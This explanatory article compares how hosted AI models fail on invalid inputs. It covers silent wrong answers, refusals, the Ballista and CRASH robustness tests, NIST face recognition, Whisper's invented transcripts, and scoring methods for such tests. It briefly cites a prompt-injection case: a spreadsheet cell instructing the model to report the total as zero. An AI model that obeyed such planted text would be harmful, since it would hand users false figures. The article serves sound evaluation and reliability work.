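# Comparing how third-party AI models fail on invalid inputs

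## What is tested, and what counts as an invalid input and a failure

A third-party AI model is a model that its user neither trained nor controls. Companies pay to use such models by the request. For example, a bank's document reader or a travel firm's chat assistant sends text over the internet to a model that another company runs, and the product depends on the reply. Most of these models are large language models, which write their replies one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the host is the company that runs it and answers requests at an endpoint, a network address for a named model. Often one company does both.

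The phrase "third party" also describes testers who are independent of the model's maker. A test often has a third-party model without a third-party tester, or the reverse. A company that tests a bought-in model before launch is testing a third-party model, but it has its own product at stake. An institute that tests a laboratory's new model before release is a third-party tester, but the laboratory owns the model. Here, "third-party model" means the bought-in model, and "outside tester" means someone who does not work for the model's maker.

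### The path of a request

For example, a sales office keeps its orders in a spreadsheet of 1,200 rows. An employee uploads the file to an assistant and asks for the total of the "amount" column, which is 94,310. But because of a connection problem during the upload, only the first 731 rows arrive, and they add up to 57,862.

The application (the assistant) packs the question and the file into a request, usually in JSON, a text format for structured data, and sends it to the host's interface. Web servers report the result of each request with a number called an HTTP status code. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean a fault in the request, and codes in the 500s mean a fault at the server. *Claude API errors*, Anthropic's reference page for its Claude models, lists 400 for a problem with a request's format or content and 413 for a request that is too large. Cloudflare, a separate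 network company, returns the 413 before the request reaches Anthropic's servers.

Filters look for content that the host's policy forbids. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which can end a reply partway through. The serving software splits the text into tokens, schedules it alongside other customers' requests and runs the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. An output parser then turns the model's tokens into the form that the application expects, which may be ordinary text or a call to a tool, a program that the model can use. For a long column of amounts, the tool would probably be a code interpreter to add them. The tool's result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats until there is a final answer. The harness, the code that runs this loop, often belongs to the application rather than the host.

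An outside tester usually sees only the two ends of this path, the request and the response. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* calls this kind of testing black-box monitoring, which it defines as "testing externally visible behavior as a user would see it." This limited view makes it hard to tell where a failure began. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts fifteen failure modes by whether they occur in the model's reasoning, in the input and context, or in the surrounding system and its operation. A tester who receives the answer 57,862 cannot apply this scheme, because the upload may have lost the rows, the harness may have cut them, or the model may have skipped them.

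The harness is a more likely cause of invalid inputs than one might think. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) examined their own system, which searched computer activity logs for the causes of faults. Over 720 runs, their harness truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before the model received them, and every truncation left broken JSON. Lack of room was not the reason, since the largest prompt filled 5.75% of the model's context window. They also read the code of seven popular agent frameworks and found two that cut tool output by position, without regard to its structure. One of them, smolagents, removes the middle of any tool output over 20,000 characters. A long list of orders cut this way would keep its header and last rows, and so look fairly complete.

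Other software between the application and the model hides some failures. By default, Anthropic's client library retries a request up to twice after a server error or a dropped connection. The application may then receive one slow but successful response after the server has failed twice.

### Five kinds of invalid input

Engineers were deliberately testing systems with faulty inputs long before language models existed. *Robustness testing*, a research group's overview last modified in 2013, cites the standard IEEE definition of robustness, which is the degree to which a system works correctly when given "exceptional inputs" or placed in a stressful environment. Invalid inputs are a narrower category than exceptional ones, because they break the format, the meaning or the assumptions under which a normal answer would be correct. Tests of AI models include five kinds of invalid input, all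 of which the sales office could produce.

A malformed request breaks the rules of the interface, for instance by setting the maximum reply length to minus one token. Degenerate content follows those rules but gives the model little or nothing to answer, because it is empty, garbled or far too long. For example, an employee might press enter before typing anything. LatticeFlow AI's *Malformed Inputs*, a test the company sells to businesses, covers six kinds of degenerate content, from blank messages to keyboard mashing. Its example of the danger is a booking assistant that responds to a string of random letters by starting a cancellation and asking for the customer's booking reference.

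An ill-posed question is clearly worded but has a false or missing premise, as when the employee asks for the total of a "refunds" column that the file does not contain. Corrupted material, such as the cut-off spreadsheet, reaches the model from a file or a tool, and it may not look damaged. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes requests to public research databases for more records per page than the databases allow. Six of the 14 databases that could be tested returned fewer records with a success code and no warning. Adversarial inputs can take the form of any of the other kinds, but they come from someone who wants the system to fail. For example, one cell of the order list might contain a sentence that instructs the model to report the total as zero.

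Some inputs look broken but are still valid. LatticeFlow AI's test includes a question about changing a seat, filled with rocket emoji and invisible characters, and the right response is to help with the seat. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to spreadsheet analysis. Seven of its edits remove or contradict the evidence a question needs, so no answer is possible. Twelve others reorder, convert or pad the same evidence, and the original answer still stands. A comparison needs both kinds of edit, because a model that rejected every file would look perfect if tested only on the first kind.

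### Why a well-formed request can still be invalid

Format checks catch malformed requests and very little else. Suppose the orders are in a CSV file, which is plain text with one record per line. Nothing in a CSV file declares how many lines there should be or marks the last one. If the upload stops at the end of a line, what arrives is a perfectly good file of 731 orders, and the request that carries it is perfectly good JSON. (An Excel workbook would behave differently. It is a compressed archive with its index at the end, so a truncated copy usually fails to open.)

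The web standard RFC 4918, as quoted in devtool.tech's *422 Unprocessable Entity*, reserves status code 422 for requests that have correct syntax but contain instructions the server cannot process. A server can return that code only if someone has written the rule in a form it can check, and usually nobody has. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,501 public descriptions of web services, which contained 721,320 parameters. Only 15.2% of the parameters had a machine-checkable constraint. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one constraint appeared only in text written for human readers.

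In one people-search service, a query for vice presidents at companies of a certain size found 28,417 people under the spelling "vp" and none under "vice_president". When the size range had a hyphen instead of a comma, the count rose to 160,884, the same as with no size limit. All of these replies carried code 200. Across 27 vendors, all 111 altered requests that broke a machine-checkable rule produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed without any signal. Several authors work for Monid, whose gateway carried the calls, so the choice of vendors is not neutral, but the count of public documents does not depend on the gateway.

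These were data services, not AI models, but a language model is, if anything, less able to detect invalid inputs, because its main input is free text and there is no schema for checking that a file is complete.

### What can come back

An error code is the easiest outcome to deal with. If the application sent the file's length in advance, the receiving software could detect that the file is incomplete and return a 400. In a timeout, something on the path waits until a deadline for data that never arrives; Anthropic's code for this is 504. An outcome is an explicit failure when the user gets no usable result but does get a signal such as an error code or a timeout. An error message that identifies the incomplete file is more useful than a bare 500 because the user also learns what to fix.

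Empty replies are hard to classify because they come with neither an error signal nor a wrong number, so it seems best to count them separately. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* warns that Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens with no content, marked as a normal finish, typically just after a tool returns its result. The status code is 200. Sample code on the same page substitutes an empty string when a reply has no text, and an application that did the same could print a blank where the total should be.

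A refusal is a response that declines the task, whatever the reason. For example, a filter might wrongly flag the customers' names in the order list as a privacy violation, and the employee would learn nothing about the missing rows. Anthropic returns a refusal by its safety classifiers as an ordinary HTTP 200 response, with "refusal" in the field that gives the reason for stopping.

A correct rejection identifies the input as invalid and does not treat it as valid. For example, a model asked to total a column might reply that the file breaks off after row 731, so it cannot total the whole column. The literature uses terms for this loosely. Shi and colleagues' "full refusal" is a correct rejection, since they require the model's stated reason to match the actual defect. In their "partial refusal", the model mentions the problem but still gives a speculative answer, and scoring rules differ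 in how much credit they give it.

A model can detect that rows are missing only if something reveals the loss, such as a last line that stops mid-number or a remark by the employee about 1,200 orders. If the cut is clean and there is no other clue, the test is unfair. Shi and colleagues had ten experts review their damaged files and kept a case only if at least 90% of the votes were that it was valid, which removed about 14% of the candidates.

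People can disagree about the right response even when an input is visibly damaged. In LatticeFlow AI's *Candidate Screening Resilience*, a system must judge an applicant's programming experience from a CV that reads, in full, "Jane Doe - Softw". Only the reply ERROR earns credit. UNKNOWN counts as a failure, on the ground that the system classified a candidate it had no basis to assess. UNKNOWN is arguably a fair description of Jane Doe's experience, but a recruiter who reads it would not learn that the file was damaged.

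The assistant can also report the wrong total, 57,862, in the same tone it would have used for the correct one, 94,310. This is a silent failure, a wrong result presented as a normal one, and it appears to be common. Of the eight models that Shi and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, but even it gave no valid refusal on about two thirds of the unanswerable tasks. Of the failures of this type that they inspected on one of their two datasets, 74.8% were unsupported answers with no sign of a problem. The rest included cases where the model noticed the gap and calculated an answer anyway.

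Recovery means reaching the intended end state after a fault. The assistant recovers if it asks for the file again, the employee sends it, and the assistant answers 94,310. In a test that allows only one exchange, the best possible result is a correct rejection. Recovery can also happen without anyone noticing the fault. When Sehgal and colleagues restored the cutting fault in their harness, the agent found the right culprit in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 with the fault repaired, because other evidence led to the same answer. However, it needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53.

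### What ordinary monitoring would notice

Companies already monitor their services, mostly through status codes and response times. Google distinguishes explicit errors (a code 500), implicit errors (a code 200 with the wrong content) and policy errors (such as a reply that takes longer than the promised one second). Monitoring status codes catches requests that failed completely, but according to Google, only end-to-end tests can detect wrong content.

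| Outcome for the spreadsheet | What the application receives | Would monitoring of codes and response times notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Error code | HTTP 400 or 500 | Yes |
| Timeout | HTTP 504, or nothing by the deadline | Yes |
| Empty reply | HTTP 200 without text | Only with an added check for missing text |
| Refusal | HTTP 200, with a refusal mark if a filter acted | Only if someone counts the marks |
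| Correct rejection | HTTP 200 with an explanation | No |
| Confident wrong total | HTTP 200 with "57,862" | No |
| Recovery | HTTP 200 more than once, then "94,310" | At most as extra traffic |

A test can miss even explicit failures. Anthropic warns that when a host streams a reply piece by piece, an error can occur after the host has already sent the success code 200.

The more serious difficulty is that a correct rejection and a confident wrong total look alike from outside, because both are successful requests that return text. Older robustness tests did not have this problem. *Robustness testing* describes their usual standard, which was that a program that "does not crash or hang" is robust. A wrong total such as 57,862 would pass. The earliest of these tests crashed roughly 40% of the Unix programs they tried with random strings. Ballista, a later project that compared 15 versions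 of Unix, rated failures on a five-grade severity scale.

LatticeFlow AI therefore reports two figures for each model: the share of requests that produced no output, which software can count, and the share of replies that handled the input sensibly, which another AI model has to judge. This judgement needs an oracle, a rule or procedure that decides whether a response counts as a failure. The oracle for the spreadsheet is simple, because the tester cut the file and knows that the total cannot be calculated from 731 rows.

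## Earlier comparative tests of closed products: operating systems, face recognition and speech

In the 1990s, engineers who built critical systems such as rockets faced much the same problem as companies that buy AI models today. To save money, they used commercial software, usually without its source code, and they needed to know how it would handle bad input. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) gives the example of the loss of Ariane 5 flight 501. One root cause was navigation software from the older Ariane 4 that could not cope with the new rocket's flight conditions.

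The Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University tested operating systems, the software that manages a computer's files, memory and running programs. Programs request these services through function calls such as "read", which copies data from a file into memory. The POSIX standard defines such calls for Unix and related systems, so the same tests can run on systems from different vendors.

### How Ballista generates tests

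Testers normally write separate tests for each function, which requires knowing what each function is supposed to do. Kropp and colleagues avoided this by basing their tests on data types, the kinds of value that functions accept. The function "read", for example, takes a file descriptor (a number that stands for an open file), a buffer (an area of memory to copy into) and a length. For each type, they wrote a pool of test values based on their experience of software defects. The integer pool includes 0, 1, −1 and the largest integer the machine can store. The file descriptor pool includes a file open for reading, a file open for writing and a file that no longer exists.

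Ballista then tries every combination. With 13 file descriptors, 15 buffers and 16 lengths, "read" gets 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests. Seven functions had more than 5,000 combinations, and for these Ballista ran a pseudo-random sample of 5,000. In a check, sampling and exhaustive testing gave failure rates within one percentage point of each other. 190 values across 20 data types were enough to test 233 functions, and a full run took about three hours.

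Each test makes a single call in its own process, a running program with its own memory, so a crash usually ends only that test. Before the call, a short piece of code creates whatever the value needs, such as a file with particular contents and permissions, and another piece removes it afterwards. This setup lets a single call test a situation that a program would otherwise reach only after a series of calls.

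The pools contain ordinary values as well as strange ones, because one bad value can hide the failure that another would cause. On several systems, the function "write" returns normally whenever the length is zero, whatever the other values are. An invalid buffer crashes the program when the length is ordinary but not when it is zero, so a tester who used only strange values would miss the crash.

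Ballista used the usual oracle in robustness testing, which checks only that nothing crashes or hangs. The operating system reported abnormal terminations and a timer caught hangs, so nobody had to read the results one by one.

### The CRASH scale

*Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks* (Koopman, Sung and colleagues, 1997), from an earlier stage of the same work, defined five grades of failure severity, whose initials spell CRASH. The tests used two computers. One ran the operating system under test, a test program that made the calls, and a starter program that could restart the test program. The other logged the results and checked whether the first was still responding.

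| Grade | What happens | How the testers detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole system crashes or hangs, or the failure spreads to other programs | Both the test program and the starter program stop answering |
| Restart | The program that made the call hangs, and someone has to kill and restart it | The test program stops answering, but the system still lists it as active |
| Abort | The program that made the call ends abnormally, typically after touching memory it has no right to use | The test program has ended |
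| Silent | The call receives invalid input but returns no error | The log shows success where there should be an error code |
| Hindering | The call returns an error code, but the wrong one | The log shows a code that does not fit the input |

If a program tries to open a file without giving a name and the system reports success, the failure is Silent. If the only mistake is an invalid file handle and the system returns a memory error, the failure is Hindering, because the program might try to fix the wrong problem. When several values are invalid at once, an error code for any of them counts as correct on the scale.

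The grades run from most to least severe for an ordinary workstation, but other users might prefer a different order. Fault-tolerant systems usually rely on a broken part stopping quickly and visibly so that a backup can take over, which makes a hang or a Silent failure worse for them than a clean abort. Developers may also worry about Silent failures, because each one is a missed chance to catch a bug. Koopman and colleagues therefore reported a separate count for each grade rather than combining the counts into a weighted score.

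Their comparison covered Mach, HP-UX, QNX, LynxOS and FTX. FTX ran on Stratus's high-availability computers. They chose seven calls that everyday programs used most, such as opening and reading files, and ran 2,059 tests in under an hour. None of the systems had a Catastrophic failure, although an earlier version of Mach had shown 92. All except FTX had Restart failures. QNX had many Aborts, which its support staff had regarded as bugs in the application. FTX was substantially more robust overall, but it had Silent failures, so a buyer who mainly wanted to avoid those would have done better with QNX.

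A single defect can make hundreds of combinations fail, so these counts are a poor measure of how many bugs a system has. Koopman and colleagues defended them by arguing that a buyer cares how often a failure can occur, not how easy it is to fix. That seems right for a buyer, but small differences in the counts are still meaningless, and the researchers recommended considering only large ones.

### Fifteen versions of POSIX

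Another problem with adding up failures is that functions with more tests count for more. The function "close" takes only a file descriptor, so it would get 13 tests from the same pools that give "read" 3,120. If "read" failed 10% of its tests and "close" failed none, the combined failure rate would be almost 10%. Kropp and colleagues instead took the plain average of the functions' failure rates, which is 5% in this example, and called it the normalised failure rate.

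On the ten operating systems they tested in 1998, the normalised failure rate ranged from 9.99% for IBM's AIX to 22.69% for QNX. Between 42% and 63% of the functions on each system failed at least once. Dividing total failures by total tests would have changed the ranking, giving Irix the lowest rate, at about 16.5%, and putting AIX third, at about 18.1%. The rates exclude Catastrophic failures, because a crash of that kind tends to destroy the record of the test. Irix's rate therefore leaves out a function that crashed the whole machine, which someone had to reboot by hand.

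The plain average gives a rarely used function as much weight as a common one. Kropp and colleagues considered weighting functions by use but decided that applications differ too much for one set of weights to suit them all. The rates also depend on the pool of test values, so they are useful for comparing systems but are a poor guide to how often a system would fail in normal use. The comparison is also imperfect because vendors supplied different parts of the standard. AIX had 186 of the 233 functions, while Digital Unix had all of them.

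*The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems* (Koopman and DeVale, 2000) extended the comparison to fifteen versions from ten vendors, with more than a million tests. Koopman and DeVale reported results only for exceptional tests, which are calls with at least one unacceptable value. Depending on the system, 55% to 76% of these tests produced an error code, the correct response. Another 18% to 33% ended in an Abort, and about 6% to 19% gave no indication of error. Individual calls completely crashed five of the fifteen systems. These figures look worse than those from 1998 partly because the earlier rates included valid calls in the total.

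Software outside the Unix family did not do much better. *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API* (Shelton, Koopman and Devale, 2000) reports over two million tests on six variants of Windows, and similar tests on Linux. Very simple programs could completely crash Windows 95, Windows 98 and Windows CE, but Windows NT, Windows 2000 and Linux never crashed. None of these three was the most robust overall. Linux handled bad system calls more gracefully, while NT and 2000 did better on the C library, a standard collection of functions for tasks such as handling text.

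### Estimating silent failures by comparing systems

The 1998 tests could not detect Silent or Hindering failures. A tester can tell that a success code is wrong only by knowing that the input was invalid for that function, and Ballista was deliberately designed without that information. Kropp and colleagues saw no practical way to add it for hundreds of functions.

Koopman and DeVale got around this by using the systems to check each other. They ran identical calls on fifteen systems that followed the same standard. If one system returns an error code for a call and another reports success, the second has probably failed silently. Testers therefore don't have to write down the correct answer for each call. The figure of 6% to 19% for tests with no indication of error comes from this kind of comparison. Investigating disagreements can also reveal features that a vendor never implemented properly,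 and about 1% to 3% of tests revealed such a gap.

The method misses a silent failure when all the systems make the same mistake. If fifteen systems all accept an invalid value without reporting an error, their results agree and the test looks like a valid call. This is a practical risk because many versions of Unix descend from the same code and can inherit the same defects. The true rate of silent failure could therefore be higher than the estimate.

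Comparing systems can also flag failures that did not happen. Suppose a program calls "write" with a zero length and an invalid buffer. A system that checks the length first has nothing to write and returns success. A system that checks the buffer first returns an error. Both responses are defensible, but a simple comparison would count the first as a Silent failure. In their 1997 study, Koopman and colleagues left such cases out of the count. They also ignored most memory overruns, because the hardware of the time could not detect a program reading slightly past the end of its data, and it would have been unreasonable to blame the operating system for that.

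### Random input and robots

Fuzz testing, an older method than Ballista, uses random characters instead of values chosen by experts. *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing* (Miller, Cooksey and Moore, 2006) traces the method to a thunderstorm. One of the researchers who developed it was working from home over a telephone line, and the storm added random characters to what he typed. These characters crashed common Unix programs. The researchers then began sending random characters to programs on purpose.

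In 1990 they crashed 25% to 33% of the utilities (small command-line programs) on six versions of Unix. *Robustness testing* gives a higher figure of roughly 40%. In 1995 they crashed 15% to 43% of the utilities on commercial systems, compared with 6% of those from GNU, a free software project. By 2006 only 10 of 135 utilities on Apple's Mac OS X crashed, but 22 of 30 graphical programs crashed or hung when they received random key presses and mouse clicks, each of which a real user could have produced.

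Miller and colleagues say they leave nonsensical output to other testing methods. This was sensible for a text utility, because a crash is easy to recognise and random characters have no correct answer.

That choice makes less sense for robots, since a robot that keeps running can do more harm than one that stops. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) reports on five years of testing 17 systems, including humanoid robots and unmanned vehicles. One robot compared its current speed with a limit. When the speed reading was "not a number", a value that computers use for undefined results, the comparison always came out false. The software never found the robot to be over the limit, so the robot sped up indefinitely, a failure that a test for crashes and hangs would have missed.

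A robot also depends on constant feedback from its sensors, so isolated bad calls like Ballista's would achieve little. Hutchison and colleagues instead let the robot or its simulation run and changed selected values in the messages between its parts, while a monitor checked safety rules such as "when motors are on, fans should never be off for more than 10 seconds". They took these rules from each system's documentation, sometimes translating English requirements into a formal language.

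About 69% of the bugs they analysed were crashes or hangs, but many of the systems had no safety specification, so the testers could look for little else. The figure therefore doesn't show that the simple oracle is good enough. In one system with a specification, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without a crash or hang. The share of quiet failures that a test finds depends heavily on whether anyone has written down what the system must not do.

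The inputs that caused the bugs were mostly simple. A single wrong value in one field was enough to trigger 42% of the bugs. But more than half of the bugs that the testers could classify needed some ordinary messages around the bad one, for example to start the robot or put it in the right mode. One vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because the software compared a negative speed with a positive limit.

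Finding a good oracle is difficult throughout the field. *A Perspective on Three Decades of Software Robustness Assessment* (Laranjeiro, 2022), which draws on a review of 145 works from 1990 to 2020, lists this among the main challenges in testing operating systems. The review left out research closely tied to AI, where the problem is even harder.

### Face recognition: counting the photographs that software rejects

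Face recognition was one of the first AI technologies to have a large independent test of closed products. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, in which developers submit compiled software that follows a published interface. NIST runs the software on its own computers with photographs that the developers have not seen. NIST does not see the source code, but it holds a fixed copy of the product.

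The software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face, then compares two templates and returns a similarity score. Sometimes it produces no usable template, perhaps because it finds no face or hits an error. NIST calls this a failure to enrol, and the failure-to-enrol rate is the share of attempts to make a template that end this way.

NIST counts a template as failed if the product returns an error code. Some products return a success code with an almost empty template, so NIST also counts a template as failed if it is far smaller than the product's usual one. In Ballista's terms, this size check detects a Silent failure, and it requires no knowledge of how the software works.

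NIST counts failures to enrol in its accuracy figures. It treats any comparison that involves a failed template as if it had produced a low similarity score, which amounts to a finding that the two photographs show different people. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person twice. The software fails to make a template for 10 pairs and wrongly rejects 20 of the other 990. Its false non-match rate, the share of same-person pairs that it rejects, is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. If NIST dropped the failed pairs, the rate would be about 2%, and a developer could improve its score by refusing difficult photographs.

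The same rule has the opposite effect on pairs of different people. A failed template can never produce a false match, so rejecting many photographs slightly lowers a product's false match rate. Counting failures this way is reasonable at a border gate, where a traveller whose photograph fails goes to a human officer. It would be less reasonable to read the lower rate as a sign of better recognition.

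### Speech: text that nobody said

Silence is a natural degenerate input for speech recognition. A recording with long pauses is valid, but the correct output for the pauses is no text. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied how OpenAI's speech service, Whisper, transcribed such recordings. They used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes people with aphasia and a comparison group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and people who have it tend to pause for longer.

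Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or a false claim about a person. They occurred more often for speakers with aphasia and in recordings with a larger share of time without speech. The invented text was fluent and came with no warning, so a reader without the recording would have had no reason to doubt it.

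Whisper often invented different text each time, so Koenecke and colleagues looked for inventions by sending the recordings through the service twice and examining the ones whose transcripts differed. This resembles Ballista's comparison of operating systems, except that it compares two outputs from the same product. It has the same weakness, since it could miss a sentence that Whisper invented identically both times.

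The search produced 187 clips for which Whisper had invented text. The researchers then gave these clips to speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable inventions. This is good evidence that the clips did not make invented text unavoidable, but weaker evidence that the other services never invent text, because the researchers chose the clips because Whisper had failed on them. A fair comparison of rates would have required the same search of every service's transcripts of the whole collection.

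When the researchers tried Whisper again later in 2023, it did better on the affected clips but still invented some text. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper recordings of sounds other than speech. They found that certain invented phrases recurred, so they built a list of these phrases and removed them from transcripts. This doesn't work for inventions specific to one recording.

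### Specifications, fixed versions and repeatable outputs

When two operating systems handled a call differently, researchers could check the POSIX standard, though it sometimes left the answer open. Speech transcripts can be checked almost as well, because a person can listen to the recording and hear whether anyone said the words. Where robots had no explicit safety rules, Hutchison and colleagues inferred some from the documentation. They found 19 bugs this way, and the developers fixed most of them, which suggests that the inferred rules were usually right. A hosted language model rarely comes with documentation of how it should respond to an empty message or a cut-off spreadsheet, so testers have to write the rule themselves and justify it.

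The operating systems and face recognition products also had fixed versions. QNX 4.24 is the same software for everyone who installs it, and a product that a developer submits to NIST does not change after submission. Whisper's hosted service could change between the first test and the re-run without the testers doing anything, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement on the affected clips.

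The failures Ballista found were also easy to repeat. In nearly every case they checked, Kropp and colleagues could reproduce the failure by extracting a single test into a small program. The exceptions were some complete system crashes, which appeared only after two or three calls in a row. The robots were less predictable because timing and sensor noise differed from run to run. Hutchison and colleagues therefore recorded every message and, where the system allowed it, replayed the recording. A tester of a hosted model can also save every request and response, but resending a request shows only how the endpoint behaves now.

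## How a comparative failure test is designed and scored

Suppose the company behind the spreadsheet assistant is choosing between models A and B. It damages 1,000 order files, sends each one to both models and counts the outcomes. The winner can depend on choices that have little to do with the models, such as how to count a request that ends in a server error. The company should make these choices before seeing any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the rule that favours the model it prefers.

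Government bodies have begun to publish guidance on automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, then built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Both guides mainly cover measuring what models can do, so anyone testing how models fail has to adapt them.

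### Inputs and valid controls

Each invalid input should have one known defect, so that the tester knows the right response. It should also have a valid control, which is as similar as possible but has no defect. For example, the control for an order file cut off after row 731 is the complete file with the same question. If a model rejects the cut file but totals the complete one, the cut probably caused the rejection. If it rejects both, the cause is something else, perhaps the length of the file. Some controls should look odd but still be valid, like the reordered and padded spreadsheets that Shi and colleagues used, because tidy files are too easy.

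Suppose model C rejects 95% of invalid inputs and model D rejects 80%. C looks better until the tester sends valid controls, of which C rejects 40% and D only 5%. A measure called Youden's J subtracts the rejection rate on valid inputs from the rate on invalid ones:

- Model C: J = 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55
- Model D: J = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75

A model that rejects everything has a J of 0, and so does a model that rejects nothing. J also has the advantage that, unlike plain accuracy, it doesn't depend on the proportion of invalid inputs. If 900 of 1,000 inputs are invalid, C handles 91.5% correctly and D 81.5%. If half are invalid, C drops to 77.5% and D rises to 87.5%, but each model's J stays the same.

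However, J treats a missed defect and a false alarm as equally serious. Suppose the sales office sends 10,000 files, of which 100 are damaged. C catches 95 of the damaged files and D catches 80, but C also rejects 3,960 good files, compared with 495 for D. That is 231 extra false alarms for each extra damaged file caught, so C is the better choice only if a missed defect is more than 231 times as serious as a false alarm. Testers should therefore report both rates as well as J. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, similarly tests whether an application is too cautious to be helpful, alongside its tests for harmful content and data leaks. IMDA also rejects a universal pass mark, since a medical diagnosis application needs a different level of accuracy from a customer enquiry desk.

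Testers often need to adjust their prompts and scoring rules before the main test, and they should use separate inputs for this. For example, a tester might notice that model A's rejections often contain "appears incomplete" and program the scorer to look for that phrase. The scorer would then miss model B's rejections, which usually say "cut off", and model B would unfairly score lower. The International Network describes tuning on the final test data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five items for a first look, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages.

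The scoring rules should always be the same for both models. Whether the prompts should also be the same depends on the purpose of the test. A company that will use one fixed prompt should test that prompt, but one that will tailor its prompt to the model it buys could reasonably tune a prompt for each. Alternating between the models is also sensible, because an hour-long outage could otherwise affect only one of them.

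### Choosing an oracle

Suppose the company has instructed the assistant to give the total as a bare number, and the assistant has a tool that writes the total into a monthly report. The table shows how five oracles would score two possible replies to the cut-off file.

| Oracle | "57,862" | "The file breaks off after row 731, so I cannot total it" |
|---|---|---|
| Status code | Pass | Pass |
| Schema check that requires a number | Pass | Fail |
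| End state: the total in the report should stay blank | Fail, if the assistant wrote it there | Pass |
| Model as judge, with a note about the cut | Usually fail | Usually pass |
| Human coder, with a note about the cut | Fail | Pass |

Status codes are easy to check, but they depend on each company's conventions. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* treats safety refusals as normal responses, whereas DataRobot, which sells AI software to businesses, has a filter that can return a 400 for some adversarial prompts. DataRobot's *safety_refusal*, a test of whether agents decline harmful requests, marks these cases as inconclusive because the judge failed, not the agent. When a refusal cuts a reply short, Anthropic tells developers to discard the text before it. A tester who ignores the refusal mark could grade the partial reply as the model's answer.

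Schema and pattern checks can score replies to invalid inputs the wrong way round. In the table, they pass the wrong total because it is a number and fail the correct rejection because it is a sentence. Inspect, a testing package from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has scorers that search for an expected pattern and, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, mark a reply as incorrect if the pattern is absent. This is sensible for ordinary questions, where following the format is part of the task. For a damaged file, the tester could allow a special reply such as ERROR, but this hints that some files are bad and might make the model reject more files. Valid controls would show whether it also rejects more good ones.

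End-state checks look at what the system has changed, such as a report or a customer's booking. They are the natural choice for testing recovery because they ignore how confident the model sounds and can credit any route to the right result. However, they can miss harm along the way. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers describe checking full transcripts from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, for broken rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds, which the final accuracy scores did not reveal. The researchers also found mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, which could make an agent that solved a task correctly and confidently look overconfident.

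A model used as a judge can read free text quickly, and many testing packages now include one. NVIDIA's *Scoring* lists a judge alongside text comparison, pattern matching, schema checks and running code. But the judge may miss the same defects as the models it grades. If nobody tells it that the file is incomplete, it may well accept 57,862. Testers should therefore describe the defect to the judge, then compare its verdicts with people's.

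Checking automated scorers against human grades is a lot of work. Microsoft (2026) had members of its AI Red Team and outside experts spend months grading several hundred replies by hand to check the scorers in PyRIT, its tool for attacking AI systems. Microsoft reports precision (the share of the scorer's positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that the scorer finds), because accuracy can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other.

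Judges' errors distort measured failure rates predictably. Suppose a judge detects 90% of silent failures and wrongly flags 5% of good replies. If 10% of a model's replies are silent failures, the judge will flag 13.5% of all replies, 9% correctly and 4.5% by mistake. A tester who knows both error rates can calculate the true rate: (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10. This works only if the judge is equally accurate for both models. It might be more lenient towards one model's writing style, so the sample that people check should include plenty of replies from each.

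Human coders make mistakes too, and they can disagree about what counts as a rejection. Their raw agreement rate can overstate their reliability when one outcome dominates. Suppose two coders each label 85 of 100 replies as correct rejections and 15 as something else, and they agree on 90. If they had labelled replies at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 74.5. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible: (90 − 74.5) ÷ (100 − 74.5), or about 0.61, which is respectable but much less impressive than 90%. Coders should not know which model wrote a reply, though the style may reveal it.

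### Outcome classes for hosted models

The CRASH scale, which Koopman and colleagues devised for operating systems, is a reasonable starting point for classifying how hosted models fail. The mapping below is a suggestion, not an established standard.

| CRASH grade | Nearest equivalent for a hosted model | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The endpoint also stops answering valid requests, including those of other customers | An outside tester cannot see other customers' requests, and the host may replace a crashed server within seconds |
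| Restart | No reply arrives before the deadline | The tester sets the deadline, and a model that reasons for ten minutes may look like one that hangs |
| Abort | The host returns a code in the 500s, or the reply breaks off | The cause may be an unrelated outage |
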